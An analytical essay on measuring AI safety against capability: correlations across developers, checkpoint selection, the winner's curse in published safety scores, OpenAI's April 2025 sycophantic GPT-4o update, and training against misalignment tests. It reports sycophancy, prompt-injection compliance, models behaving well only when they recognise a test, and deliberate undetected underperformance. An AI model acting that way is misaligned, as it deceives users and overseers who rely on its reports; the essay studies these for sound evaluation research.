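A correlation across models from several developers mixes two relations. One is whether a developer's more capable models are safer than its other models. The other is whether developers with more capable models on average also have safer ones. If developers account for a share b of the variance in capability and a share c of the variance in safety, the overall Pearson correlation is

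r = √(b·c) × r(between) + √((1 − b)(1 − c)) × r(within).

Here r(between) is the correlation between developers' average scores, weighted by their numbers of models, and r(within) is the correlation between models' distances from their own developer's averages. Suppose differences between developers account for half the variance in each score, and the correlation within each developer is +0.50. If developers' averages correlate at −0.90, the overall correlation is 0.5 × (−0.90) + 0.5 × 0.50 = −0.20. The panel then shows a trade-off between capability and safety, even though each developer's more capable models tend to be safer.

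This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation across groups disappears or reverses within them. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found an extreme case when comparing a model's confidence with how far it relies on its written reasoning. The correlation between the two was −0.97 when each language's results were averaged, but practically zero within each language.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a rank correlation between capability and safety for each of the six organisations with at least four models in the larger panel.

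| Organisation | Models | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | +0.80 | −0.90 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.67 | +0.71 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.64 | +0.59 |
| Google | 4 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Weighted average | | +0.26 | −0.14 |

Most of these figures mean little on their own. Even if capability and safety were unrelated, a set of four models would show a rank correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, three times out of four. Some organisations' models also cover a narrow range of capability. The table suggests that no single relation holds for every developer, though even this is uncertain with so few models.

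The differences between developers are clearer. Across 33 models from seven organisations, the developer accounted for about 34% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks that capability did not predict, and 57% of the equivalent variation in resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers left out one organisation at a time, the first figure stayed between 27% and 39%, and the second between 41% and 69%. Three models with similar capability scores, o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, had safety scores of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 in the blackmail and leaking scenarios.

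Developers' safety policies and training are a plausible cause, but the audit can't separate them from other differences between organisations. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge and reasoning, not skill as an agent, so some of the apparent differences between developers could be differences in capability that these tests miss.

The UK AI Security Institute found similar variation when it tested more than 30 leading systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes vulnerabilities in every system, but two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to defeat their safeguards for certain requests. According to the report, how well safeguards work depends on the provider, the type of harmful request and whether the model has open weights. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* says the testers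 also found that more capable models didn't necessarily have better safeguards.

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of these differences. *HEARSAYBENCH* (October 2026) tests how models handle human rights in everyday situations and scores 15 models separately on capability and on avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.58 and 0.05 higher than Gemini 3 Flash.

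A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain these small safety gains, because no model averaged more than 3.08 for avoiding harm, while the best reached 4.76 for tone. But three comparisons in two model families can't establish a general rule, and differences as small as 0.05 could easily be noise.

*ELBench* (August 2026), a benchmark for educational models, shows how scores from a small, mixed group of models can suggest a trade-off between safety and capability. Across nine models, safety correlated at −0.35 with general capability and −0.83 with basic education. General models developed in China had the highest safety scores, and the three American models were among the bottom four. Two of the American models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, led on general capability. The correlation with general capability could therefore reflect a difference between the two countries' developers,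 or between their ideas of safety, without any trade-off within either group. It could also be due to chance, since its 95% interval with nine models runs from about −0.8 to +0.4. The correlation with basic education is harder to dismiss, although it is one of several from the same small group.

A buyer who narrowed this panel by overall score could encounter Berkson's paradox. Six of the nine models were indistinguishable overall, but their safety scores differed by up to 19.5 points. Because the overall score includes safety, any trade-off among those six between safety and the other components would partly result from how the score is calculated.

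### Do safety tests agree with one another?

If safety tests rank models differently, no single correlation can describe how capability relates to safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break ethical or legal rules under pressure to meet a target. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings.

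Part of the disagreement comes from tests that barely separated the models. On InjecAgent, ten of the 12 models had an attack success rate of zero, so the test cannot rank those ten. On AgentHarm, eight of the 11 models with results scored between 0.04 and 0.12 (higher is less safe). The test had only 50 tasks, so the confidence intervals of those eight overlap. The low agreement may therefore be partly noise, a problem that Perlitz and colleagues warned about in capability benchmarks.

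Some models' safety rankings differ too much between benchmarks for noise to explain. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the fewest rules on ODCV-Bench, but it, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed hidden instructions every time on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues suggest that these capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's. They also warn of "security by incompetence", where a weaker agent appears safe because it can't carry out the attack.

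The AgentDojo result is surprising because the same three models never followed hidden instructions on InjecAgent, which tests a similar weakness. Li and colleagues calculated the AgentDojo attack rate as one minus the benchmark's security score. If that score already measured successful attacks, the subtraction would have reversed the models' safety ranking. They defend the result by noting that the models ranked similarly in most of AgentDojo's simulated workspaces, but a reversed ranking would be just as consistent across workspaces.

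There is no direct evidence of such an error, but it would change the result substantially. Recalculating W from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, gives 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises it to 0.56, a level of agreement that would be unlikely by chance. Until someone checks the AgentDojo scale, the study is weak evidence that safety tests disagree in general.

Tests of similar behaviour can agree quite well. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, AgentHarm safety correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models, after adjusting for capability. The interval, which allows for similarities between models from the same organisation, ran from 0.17 to 0.97. The obvious explanation is that both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, which suggests that they share a trait that MMLU and GPQA don't measure. But after the same adjustment, neither AgentHarm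 nor the other benchmarks showed a clear relation with avoiding blackmail and leaks.

Most safety benchmarks cover only part of what people mean by safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only risks their designers had already identified, and 68% rely on single exchanges with a model. A pass-or-fail rate is the main or only result for 79%, and only 36 benchmarks distinguish more severe harm from less severe harm.

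Leaving out severity is a particular problem when comparing models of different capability. If a weak model and a strong one both comply with 5% of harmful requests, they get the same safety score, but the strong model's answers may be much more dangerous. Yu and colleagues make this point by noting that GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at almost everything, including harmful tasks that GPT-2 can't do at all. Risk could therefore grow with capability even if the failure rate had zero correlation with it.

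Changing a model and measuring the result gives better evidence of cause than comparing finished models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) examined models after fine-tuning, a short period of extra training. One concern was that this training could make a model forget facts, which would raise its measured misalignment without changing how it was disposed to behave. Across the fine-tuned models, changes in capability correlated only weakly with changes in four kinds of bad behaviour, from −0.04 to −0.27.

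They also compared pairs of models that had similar training and a similar change in capability, but only one model in each pair had learned from examples meant to induce misalignment. Bad behaviour increased by 0.26 on average in the models trained on those examples and fell by 0.02 in the others. Loss of capability can't explain that difference, because it was about the same in both groups.

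## What happens to safety when a run or checkpoint is picked for capability?

Suppose a developer has ten candidate models and keeps the one with the highest capability score. If capability and safety correlate at −0.3 among the ten, and their safety scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the chosen model will on average score about 1.8 points lower on safety than a typical candidate. It still has about a one-in-three chance of being safer than the average candidate, because capability explains only 9% of the variation in safety.

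The correlation that matters here is the one among a single developer's candidates, which can differ from the correlation across vendors.

### How developers choose

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that developers usually pick a run's settings by the model's accuracy or loss (a measure of prediction error) on a validation set, which is kept aside for such choices.

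*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) notes that most papers on reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers earn rewards, don't specify how they pick a checkpoint. In its own experiments, picking the highest-scoring checkpoint instead of one at a fixed point in training raised scores by 1.7 to 2.0 points on average. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that picking by training reward may yield a checkpoint that has learned to exploit flaws in the reward and does poorly on real tasks.

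Some model reports describe how developers chose a checkpoint. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares one late checkpoint with averages of several checkpoints' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An average of 13 checkpoints ranked best overall, but the developers kept the single checkpoint, which scored slightly higher on English tests (77.39% against 77.28%). *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes averaging the best few checkpoints, typically picked by a measure such as perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes tracking progress during training by averaging recent checkpoints in three ways and taking the best average on 12 benchmarks. That average scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint alone. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reading, reasoning, mathematics and programming, but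 not safety.

Picking a run's best checkpoint can improve capability less than it appears to. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) studied 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points. The checkpoint that scored best on half of the test questions beat the run's final checkpoint by 1.33 points on those questions. On the other half, it beat the final checkpoint by only 0.05 points (95% interval −0.22 to +0.34), so nearly all of the apparent gain was due to the winner's curse.

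Increasing the number of validation questions from 32 to about 300 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on new questions by 0.32 points in 60 of the mathematics runs. Even then, its lead over the final checkpoint was 0.01 points (interval −0.33 to +0.35), and picking by validation loss gave accuracy 0.7 points lower than keeping the final checkpoint. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and trained briefly on small datasets, so selection may improve accuracy more in other settings. But when several checkpoints are this close in capability, a developer could choose the safest with almost no loss of capability.

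### The expected change in safety

Let r be the correlation between the candidates' capability and safety scores, and s the standard deviation of their safety scores. Let x be a candidate's capability score, rescaled so that the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The effect of keeping the most capable of N candidates follows in three steps.

1. Split each candidate's safety into a part that capability predicts and a remainder: safety = average + r·s·x + remainder.
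2. If the relation is linear, the remainder averages zero at every level of capability, so choosing by capability doesn't change it on average.
3. If the capability scores are normally distributed, the highest of N scores is on average e(N) standard deviations above the mean, with the same e(N) as in the formula for the winner's curse.

The expected change in safety is therefore

r × s × e(N).

For the ten candidates above, this is −0.3 × 4 × 1.54, or −1.8 points. The table gives other cases, again with a standard deviation of 4 points.

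| Candidates | Correlation −0.1 | Correlation −0.3 | Correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| 10 | −0.6 | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| 100 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.0 |

If the correlation is positive, the same figures are gains instead of losses. The candidates don't have to be equally capable, since x includes real differences as well as luck. Noise in the capability scores moves r toward zero and makes the choice more like a random draw. If the correlation with true capability is −0.3 but half the variance of the capability scores is noise, r is −0.21 and the expected loss falls to 1.3 points.

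Choosing by capability leaves most of the uncertainty about safety in place. The standard deviation of the winner's safety is

s × √(1 − r² + r²v),

where v is the variance of the highest of N standard normal draws, or 0.34 for ten. In the example it is 3.9 points, hardly less than the original 4. The winner's safety will usually be somewhere between 9 points below the candidates' average and 6 points above it. A developer who wants to know how safe the winner is has to test it.

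A developer who chooses only by capability also misses a chance to improve safety. If the developer could measure safety exactly, choosing the safest of the ten candidates would gain 6.2 points over the average. Choosing the safest of the three most capable would still gain about 2 points, but would give up roughly half a standard deviation of capability. If capability and safety are unrelated, choosing by capability does not reduce safety on average, but the developer still misses the same 6.2-point gain.

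Small losses can also add up over several choices. If a developer picks the best of ten training recipes and then the best of ten runs of that recipe, with the same correlation and spread each time, the total expected loss is 3.7 points.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Research on other kinds of machine learning gives reasons to expect r to be weak in some cases and negative in others. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (test examples of the same kind as the training data). These models may behave very differently in other conditions, and a developer who looks only at held-out scores picks among them arbitrarily.

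One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the growth in infections depends only on the difference between the rate at which people infect others and the rate at which they recover. Many pairs of rates with the same difference fit the early data equally well but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. The pair the fitting procedure finds depends on where it started.

Larger models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed. All scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet, but some coped better than others with changed conditions.

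In another experiment, the researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from British genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together, so each predictor could use a different variant from each cluster with little effect on its accuracy. When they tested the predictors on people the study classed as non-British, accuracy varied much more and correlated only weakly with accuracy on the British data (Spearman 0.135). By the best-of-N formula, choosing the predictor, out of 1,000, that was most accurate on the British data would improve accuracy in the other group by only about 0.4 standard deviations.

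If a safety test resembles these changed conditions, r is close to zero while s may be large. Selecting for capability then neither harms nor protects safety. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for whatever behaviour the application requires.

### When the best scorers generalise worst

Models' accuracy on ordinary test data can also be negatively correlated with their accuracy on data from changed conditions, as Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Suppose cows appear mostly on grass in the training and ordinary test photographs but mostly on sand in the new ones. A model that relies on the background will do better on the ordinary test and worse on the new photographs.

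Their main experiment used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where the test images can come from a hospital not in the training data. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each with ten seeds, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. They then trained 24,000 more with a method that pushes models to rely on different features of the images. Among models built on the same network, accuracy on images from the new hospital typically rose with accuracy on images from the training hospitals up to a point and then fell, so beyond that point, choosing models by their accuracy on the training hospitals discarded the ones that generalised best.

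This kind of selection can also hide the trade-off from researchers. An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. To see why, Teney and colleagues kept only their models with ten passes of ordinary training and plotted those from all ten networks together. The falling pattern disappeared, leaving models with similar ordinary accuracy but very different accuracy under changed conditions, which looks like underspecification. A study that examines only the checkpoints with the best ordinary scores will likewise miss models that generalise better but have somewhat lower ordinary accuracy.

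Teney and colleagues found negative correlations of varying strength on four of five other datasets, so the pattern isn't limited to Camelyon17. The trade-off was clear on two of them, both when choosing between training methods and when choosing when to stop training. However, the researchers looked for datasets where it might occur, and they don't estimate how common it is. They also measured accuracy under changed conditions, not whether a model refuses harmful requests. Their results show that selection can lower accuracy under changed conditions, but safety tests are needed to measure how much it affects safety.

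### Safety across seeds and checkpoints

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the safety of 150 checkpoints. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on harmless questions and answers, repeating each run with five seeds and saving a checkpoint after each of five passes. They then gave each checkpoint 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, Llama checkpoints that differed only in their seed complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests.

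Part of this gap is probably luck, because the models generated their answers partly at random. With 440 requests, that randomness can give a single score a standard deviation of up to 2 points. Five equally safe checkpoints could easily differ by 4 or 5 points, and the nine-point gap was the largest of at least 20 such gaps. But the scores also varied between seeds when Fraser and colleagues removed the randomness from the answers, so the seed itself affects safety.

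Choices made before safety training may also affect safety. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models that had the same safety training. They attributed 49% of the variation in how often safeguards failed to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the later training.

Variation between seeds makes it harder to show that one training method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between medical-imaging methods whose results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A one-point lead was then unconvincing however large the test set, because more test items reduce the error in each model's score but not the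 differences between seeds. A reliable claim required a lead of more than three points. To show that a new method improves safety, a developer therefore needs several runs of each method, whereas a buyer comparing two finished models only needs good tests of those two.

Safety comparisons also depend on how researchers pick checkpoints. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, saving 20 checkpoints for each combination of model, task and method. They argue that researchers should set a capability goal, choose settings and checkpoints to meet it, and only then compare safety. Otherwise a method may look safe only because the model has learned less of its task.

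They illustrate this with LoRA, an efficient way to fine-tune a model by training a small number of added weights, and SafeLoRA, which afterwards adjusts those weights to preserve the model's safety training. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the share of harmful responses converted into a safety score.

| Method | Checkpoint picked for | Accuracy, school mathematics | Safety | Accuracy, science | Safety |
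|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Accuracy | 68.5 | 93.1 | 74.1 | 96.4 |
| SafeLoRA | Accuracy | 67.8 | 96.8 | 69.9 | 93.3 |
| SafeLoRA | Safety | 49.7 | 97.5 | 67.7 | 96.7 |

On mathematics, the SafeLoRA checkpoint picked for accuracy is much safer than the LoRA one and almost as accurate. Picking for safety instead raises safety by only 0.7 points and lowers accuracy by 18 points. On science, SafeLoRA looks slightly safer than LoRA if researchers pick its safest checkpoint, but clearly less safe if they pick its most accurate one.

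Averaged over all 16 combinations of model and task, the SafeLoRA checkpoints picked for accuracy score 1.8 points lower on safety than those picked for safety. Some gap would appear even if accuracy and safety were unrelated, because the safest checkpoint can't score lower than any other, and the winner's curse inflates the gap further. The gap therefore doesn't mean that accurate checkpoints tend to be unsafe.

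Whether r is positive or negative among checkpoints seems to depend on the model and the training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, while accuracy kept rising. After those early passes, choosing the most accurate checkpoint would therefore tend to favour safer ones. Fraser and colleagues instead found that compliance with harmful requests either rose or stayed elevated as training continued.

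An apparent loss of safety can also be a measurement error. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions and picked the most accurate checkpoint, the share of its responses judged harmful rose from 27% to 49%. But the model now often replied to safety prompts with a single letter, and the program that judged the replies labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a serious fault but a different one from giving harmful answers.

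### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it chose a model that it soon withdrew. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, making the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

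OpenAI usually tests many small changes separately, combines them into one updated model and then reviews the result. Automated tests measure abilities such as mathematics and programming, along with personality and general usefulness. Safety tests, which can block a release, mostly cover misuse by malicious users. Experienced staff also talk to the model. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the model to a small share of users to compare their reactions.

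The automated tests for this update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to check for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The release process also had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

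OpenAI traced the behaviour to several training changes in the update that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company similarly said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

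Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

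### Selection or training?

OpenAI's account describes one combined model, but a New York Times investigation found several. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and report that engineers made many versions of the update, then kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, but OpenAI released it anyway.

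The best-of-N formula helps to separate the two causes. Suppose OpenAI had scored every version on how well it avoided sycophancy. The change from the old model to HH would be

(average of the new versions − old model) + (HH − average of the new versions).

The first part is mostly due to training, and the second is due to selection. If five versions reached the A/B test, and users' approval correlated at −0.6 with avoiding sycophancy, we would expect selection to lower the score for avoiding sycophancy by 0.7 standard deviations, measured among those five. This could be a small or large share of the total, depending on how much the versions differed. OpenAI hasn't published the versions' scores, so outsiders can't calculate the split.

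The available evidence suggests training mattered more than the choice of version. A reward based on users' ratings directly encourages a model to please them, and if all the versions shared that reward, choosing another one would probably have reduced the problem without removing it. HH's predecessor, a March version called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG.

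Selection still made things worse, or at least failed to correct them. The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update's training had rewarded the same kind of feedback, so a version that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well on the test that should have exposed it. The safety tests couldn't make up for this because they set a minimum standard for other kinds of harm, and every version in the A/B test had already done well on them.

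When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG rather than an older, less sycophantic model, because GG had brought improvements in mathematics, science and programming that the company didn't want to lose.

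## How should a safety score be read when the model was selected?

Suppose a developer publishes a violation rate of 1.3% for a new model, which gave unacceptable answers to 13 of 1,000 test prompts. If the developer chose the model for its capability and only then ran the safety test, 1.3% is a fair estimate of the true rate. If the developer tested ten candidates and released the one with the fewest violations, the true rate could easily be 2%. If the developer ran the test on an earlier checkpoint, the published rate is for a different model from the one released.

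### When safety played no part in the choice

Choosing a model by capability doesn't bias a safety test run afterwards. The chosen model is as likely to be lucky on that test as unlucky, so only ordinary sampling error remains. With 13 violations in 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.7% to 2.2%.

The safety score describes only the released model. If capability and safety are negatively correlated among the candidates, the rejected ones will be safer on average. A regulator who wants to know how safe a company's training method usually makes its models would also need the rejected candidates' scores.

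The developer's decision to publish the score must not depend on the result either. *The perilous state of frontier AI* cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that leading laboratories report capability benchmarks consistently but leave most safety benchmarks blank. A blank may only mean that nobody ran the test. But suppose a developer runs five safety tests of 1,000 prompts each on a model whose true violation rate is 2% on every test, then publishes only the two lowest rates. Those two will average about 1.6%, even though no safety test affected the choice of model.

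### Which version did the developer test?

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that results come from the final checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, unless it specifies otherwise, so most scores belong to the released model. Anthropic doesn't say in that passage how many snapshots or versions there were.

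Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic notes which one it used for each test. It ran its standard tests of harmful requests on Mythos, so Fable customers get the tested model with extra filters. For the previous generation, Anthropic measured alignment on Mythos 5 and expected Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model was the same. That inference is reasonable for behavior that comes from the weights, but not for behavior that the safeguards change.

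Sometimes it is right to test a different version of the model. To measure how well Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant without safeguards. The result estimates what the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards, but a customer's risk also depends on how hard they are to defeat.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on difficult harmful prompts without the safeguards used around the model in its products. It also warns that scores for older models may come from later versions than those first launched. The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, may therefore involve an updated Sol. The comparison suits a customer deciding whether to upgrade today, but it can't be used to check what OpenAI published about Sol at launch.

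Outside testers often get unfinished models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators different iterations of a model, such as ones with and without training to avoid harm. An outside result is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester names the version. When a tester has both an early and a final version, comparing them shows how much safety changed in the last part of training.

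That change can matter more than sampling error. Suppose violation rates typically move up or down by half a percentage point between the tested checkpoint and the released model. The 1.3% figure, as an estimate for the released model, then has a standard error of √(0.36² + 0.5²), or 0.62 points, instead of 0.36. Using ten times as many prompts would only reduce it to 0.51, because the extra prompts still test the checkpoint rather than the released model. If the last stage of training tends to raise or lower safety, the estimate is also biased.

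### When the safety score helped decide

The winner's curse affects safety scores as it does any other score. If ten candidates all have a true violation rate of 2%, a test with 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, and the lowest of the ten results averages a little over 1.3%. If the model with that result is selected, its published rate is on average about a third too low. The error is smaller if the candidates tend to fail on the same prompts, and retesting the selected model on fresh prompts removes it.

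The effect is especially misleading when violations are rare. A model with a true rate of 0.2% has a 14% chance of getting through 1,000 prompts without a violation. If a developer tests ten such candidates with independent results, there is a 77% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. For a model that nobody selected on this test, a perfect score on 1,000 prompts supports the claim, at the 95% level, that the true rate is below 0.3%. For the best of ten equally safe candidates, the same score only supports a limit of about 0.5%.

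A pass mark has a similar effect even with only one candidate. Suppose a developer releases a model only if it has at most 20 violations in 1,000 prompts. A model with a true violation rate of 2% will pass slightly more than half of the time, and when it passes, its score will average 1.7%. A model with a true rate of 1% almost always passes, so its published score is hardly biased. A score just inside the limit is therefore more suspect than one far below it.

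OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use, and Anthropic states that outside testers' results contribute to its launch decisions. But a developer that releases a model despite an unfavourable result evidently didn't require a good one. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour than Claude Opus 5 in an automated audit, although less than Mythos 5. It released the model anyway, so the winner's curse has probably inflated that score less than it would a score the model needed for release.

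The choice of prompts can also favour a new model over an old one. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 5% of prompts, independently of each other, and a developer builds a test entirely from the old model's failures. The old model will score zero and the new one about 95%.

OpenAI's tests have a milder form of this problem. OpenAI built one set of prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly, and another from attacks designed to defeat its past models. It acknowledges that the older models are expected to score lower on the second set. Some of Astra's lead over them is therefore due to how OpenAI chose the prompts.

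Comparing the models on ordinary work avoids the problem, as long as nobody chose the tasks because the old model had failed on them. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

### Screening finished models or training them to pass

A safety test can also sort models into those that pass and those that fail. Suppose 100 of 1,000 finished candidates are bad, meaning they have a serious hidden fault. If the test fails 80% of bad models and 5% of good ones, 20 bad models and 855 good ones pass. Bad models then make up 2.3% of those that pass, compared with 10% of all candidates before the test.

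This calculation holds only if the developer discards every model that fails. If the developer instead keeps training the failing models until they pass, some of the bad ones will lose the fault and others will only learn to pass the test. In the worst case, all 80 bad models that failed keep the fault, so all 1,000 candidates pass and 10% of them are still bad. If half of the 80 lose the fault, 6% are bad. To match the 2.3% from discarding failures, 96% of the 80 would have to lose the fault.

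*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes this argument with a less favourable example. In the example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, one that reliably pursues what its developers intend. A misalignment test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of the others. If the developer tries ideas at random until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer penalises models for failing the test during training and the test is easy to fool, the chance probably stays close to 10%, because training turns detectable faults into undetectable ones.

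The post accepts that screening achieves little if good models are very rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as the others, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. The post also notes that developers usually use earlier results to decide what to try next rather than sampling at random, so ordinary development falls somewhere between screening and training against the test.

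A commenter objected that the post treats each idea as an independent attempt. One company's candidates share much of their training, so probably either most of them work or most don't. This makes the number of failed attempts very informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all of a developer's candidates are bad and a 90% chance that all are good, and the test has the same error rates as before.

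| Result | Chance that the released model is bad |
|---|---|
| First candidate passed | 2.3% |
| First failed, second passed | 27% |
| First three failed, fourth passed | 99% |
| Developer would have continued until one passed, number of failures unknown | 10% |

An outsider who hears only that the released model passed might assume the figure is 2.3% in every row. The calculation treats the test's mistakes as independent across candidates. If the test is likely to make the same mistake on all of them, each extra result provides less information.

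Another reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures of alignment are better used in training and others kept in reserve, since what a developer leaves out of training determines how well it can measure alignment afterwards. In the example with 1,000 candidates, training against the test would do better than screening if every repair were real, because only 2% of the models would be bad and the developer wouldn't have to discard any. But the developer needs a different test to find out whether the repairs are real.

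In each of OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra, half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra's refusal rates were high, which suggests that its training taught it to resist more than familiar attacks. It also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several messages, which OpenAI had also kept out of training.

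The evidence is weaker for one test of prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks and Sol resisted 96.23%, so Astra failed about one-eighteenth as often. But OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train Astra and to test it, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other attackers.

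A developer can train against a test without including it in the training process. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes how a developer might see bad behaviour during training and respond by fixing a reward or adding examples of better behaviour. Each response may be sensible, but after many rounds the developer has in effect optimised the model to stop showing the warning signs. Apollo Research thinks this is most serious for signals that developers try not to train against, such as a model's written reasoning.

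Screening also catches only the faults that the tests measure. The versions of GPT-4o that reached OpenAI's user trial had already done well on the company's safety tests, but none of those tests measured sycophancy.

### Models that recognise the test

A bad model that detects a safety test can behave well until the test is over. If half of the bad candidates in the example detect the test and pass, the test catches 40 of the 100 instead of 80. Then 60 of the 915 models that pass are bad, or 6.6%. If every bad candidate detects it and passes, 10.5% of the models that pass are bad, which is a higher share than with no test because the test removes only good models.

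OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. It lists this awareness as a limitation of its Astra tests and warns that finding no failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in every setting. It also found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when researchers instructed it to try. Those experiments don't show that Astra tends to do this, but they are a reason to doubt that the test's detection rate is as high for Astra as for earlier models.

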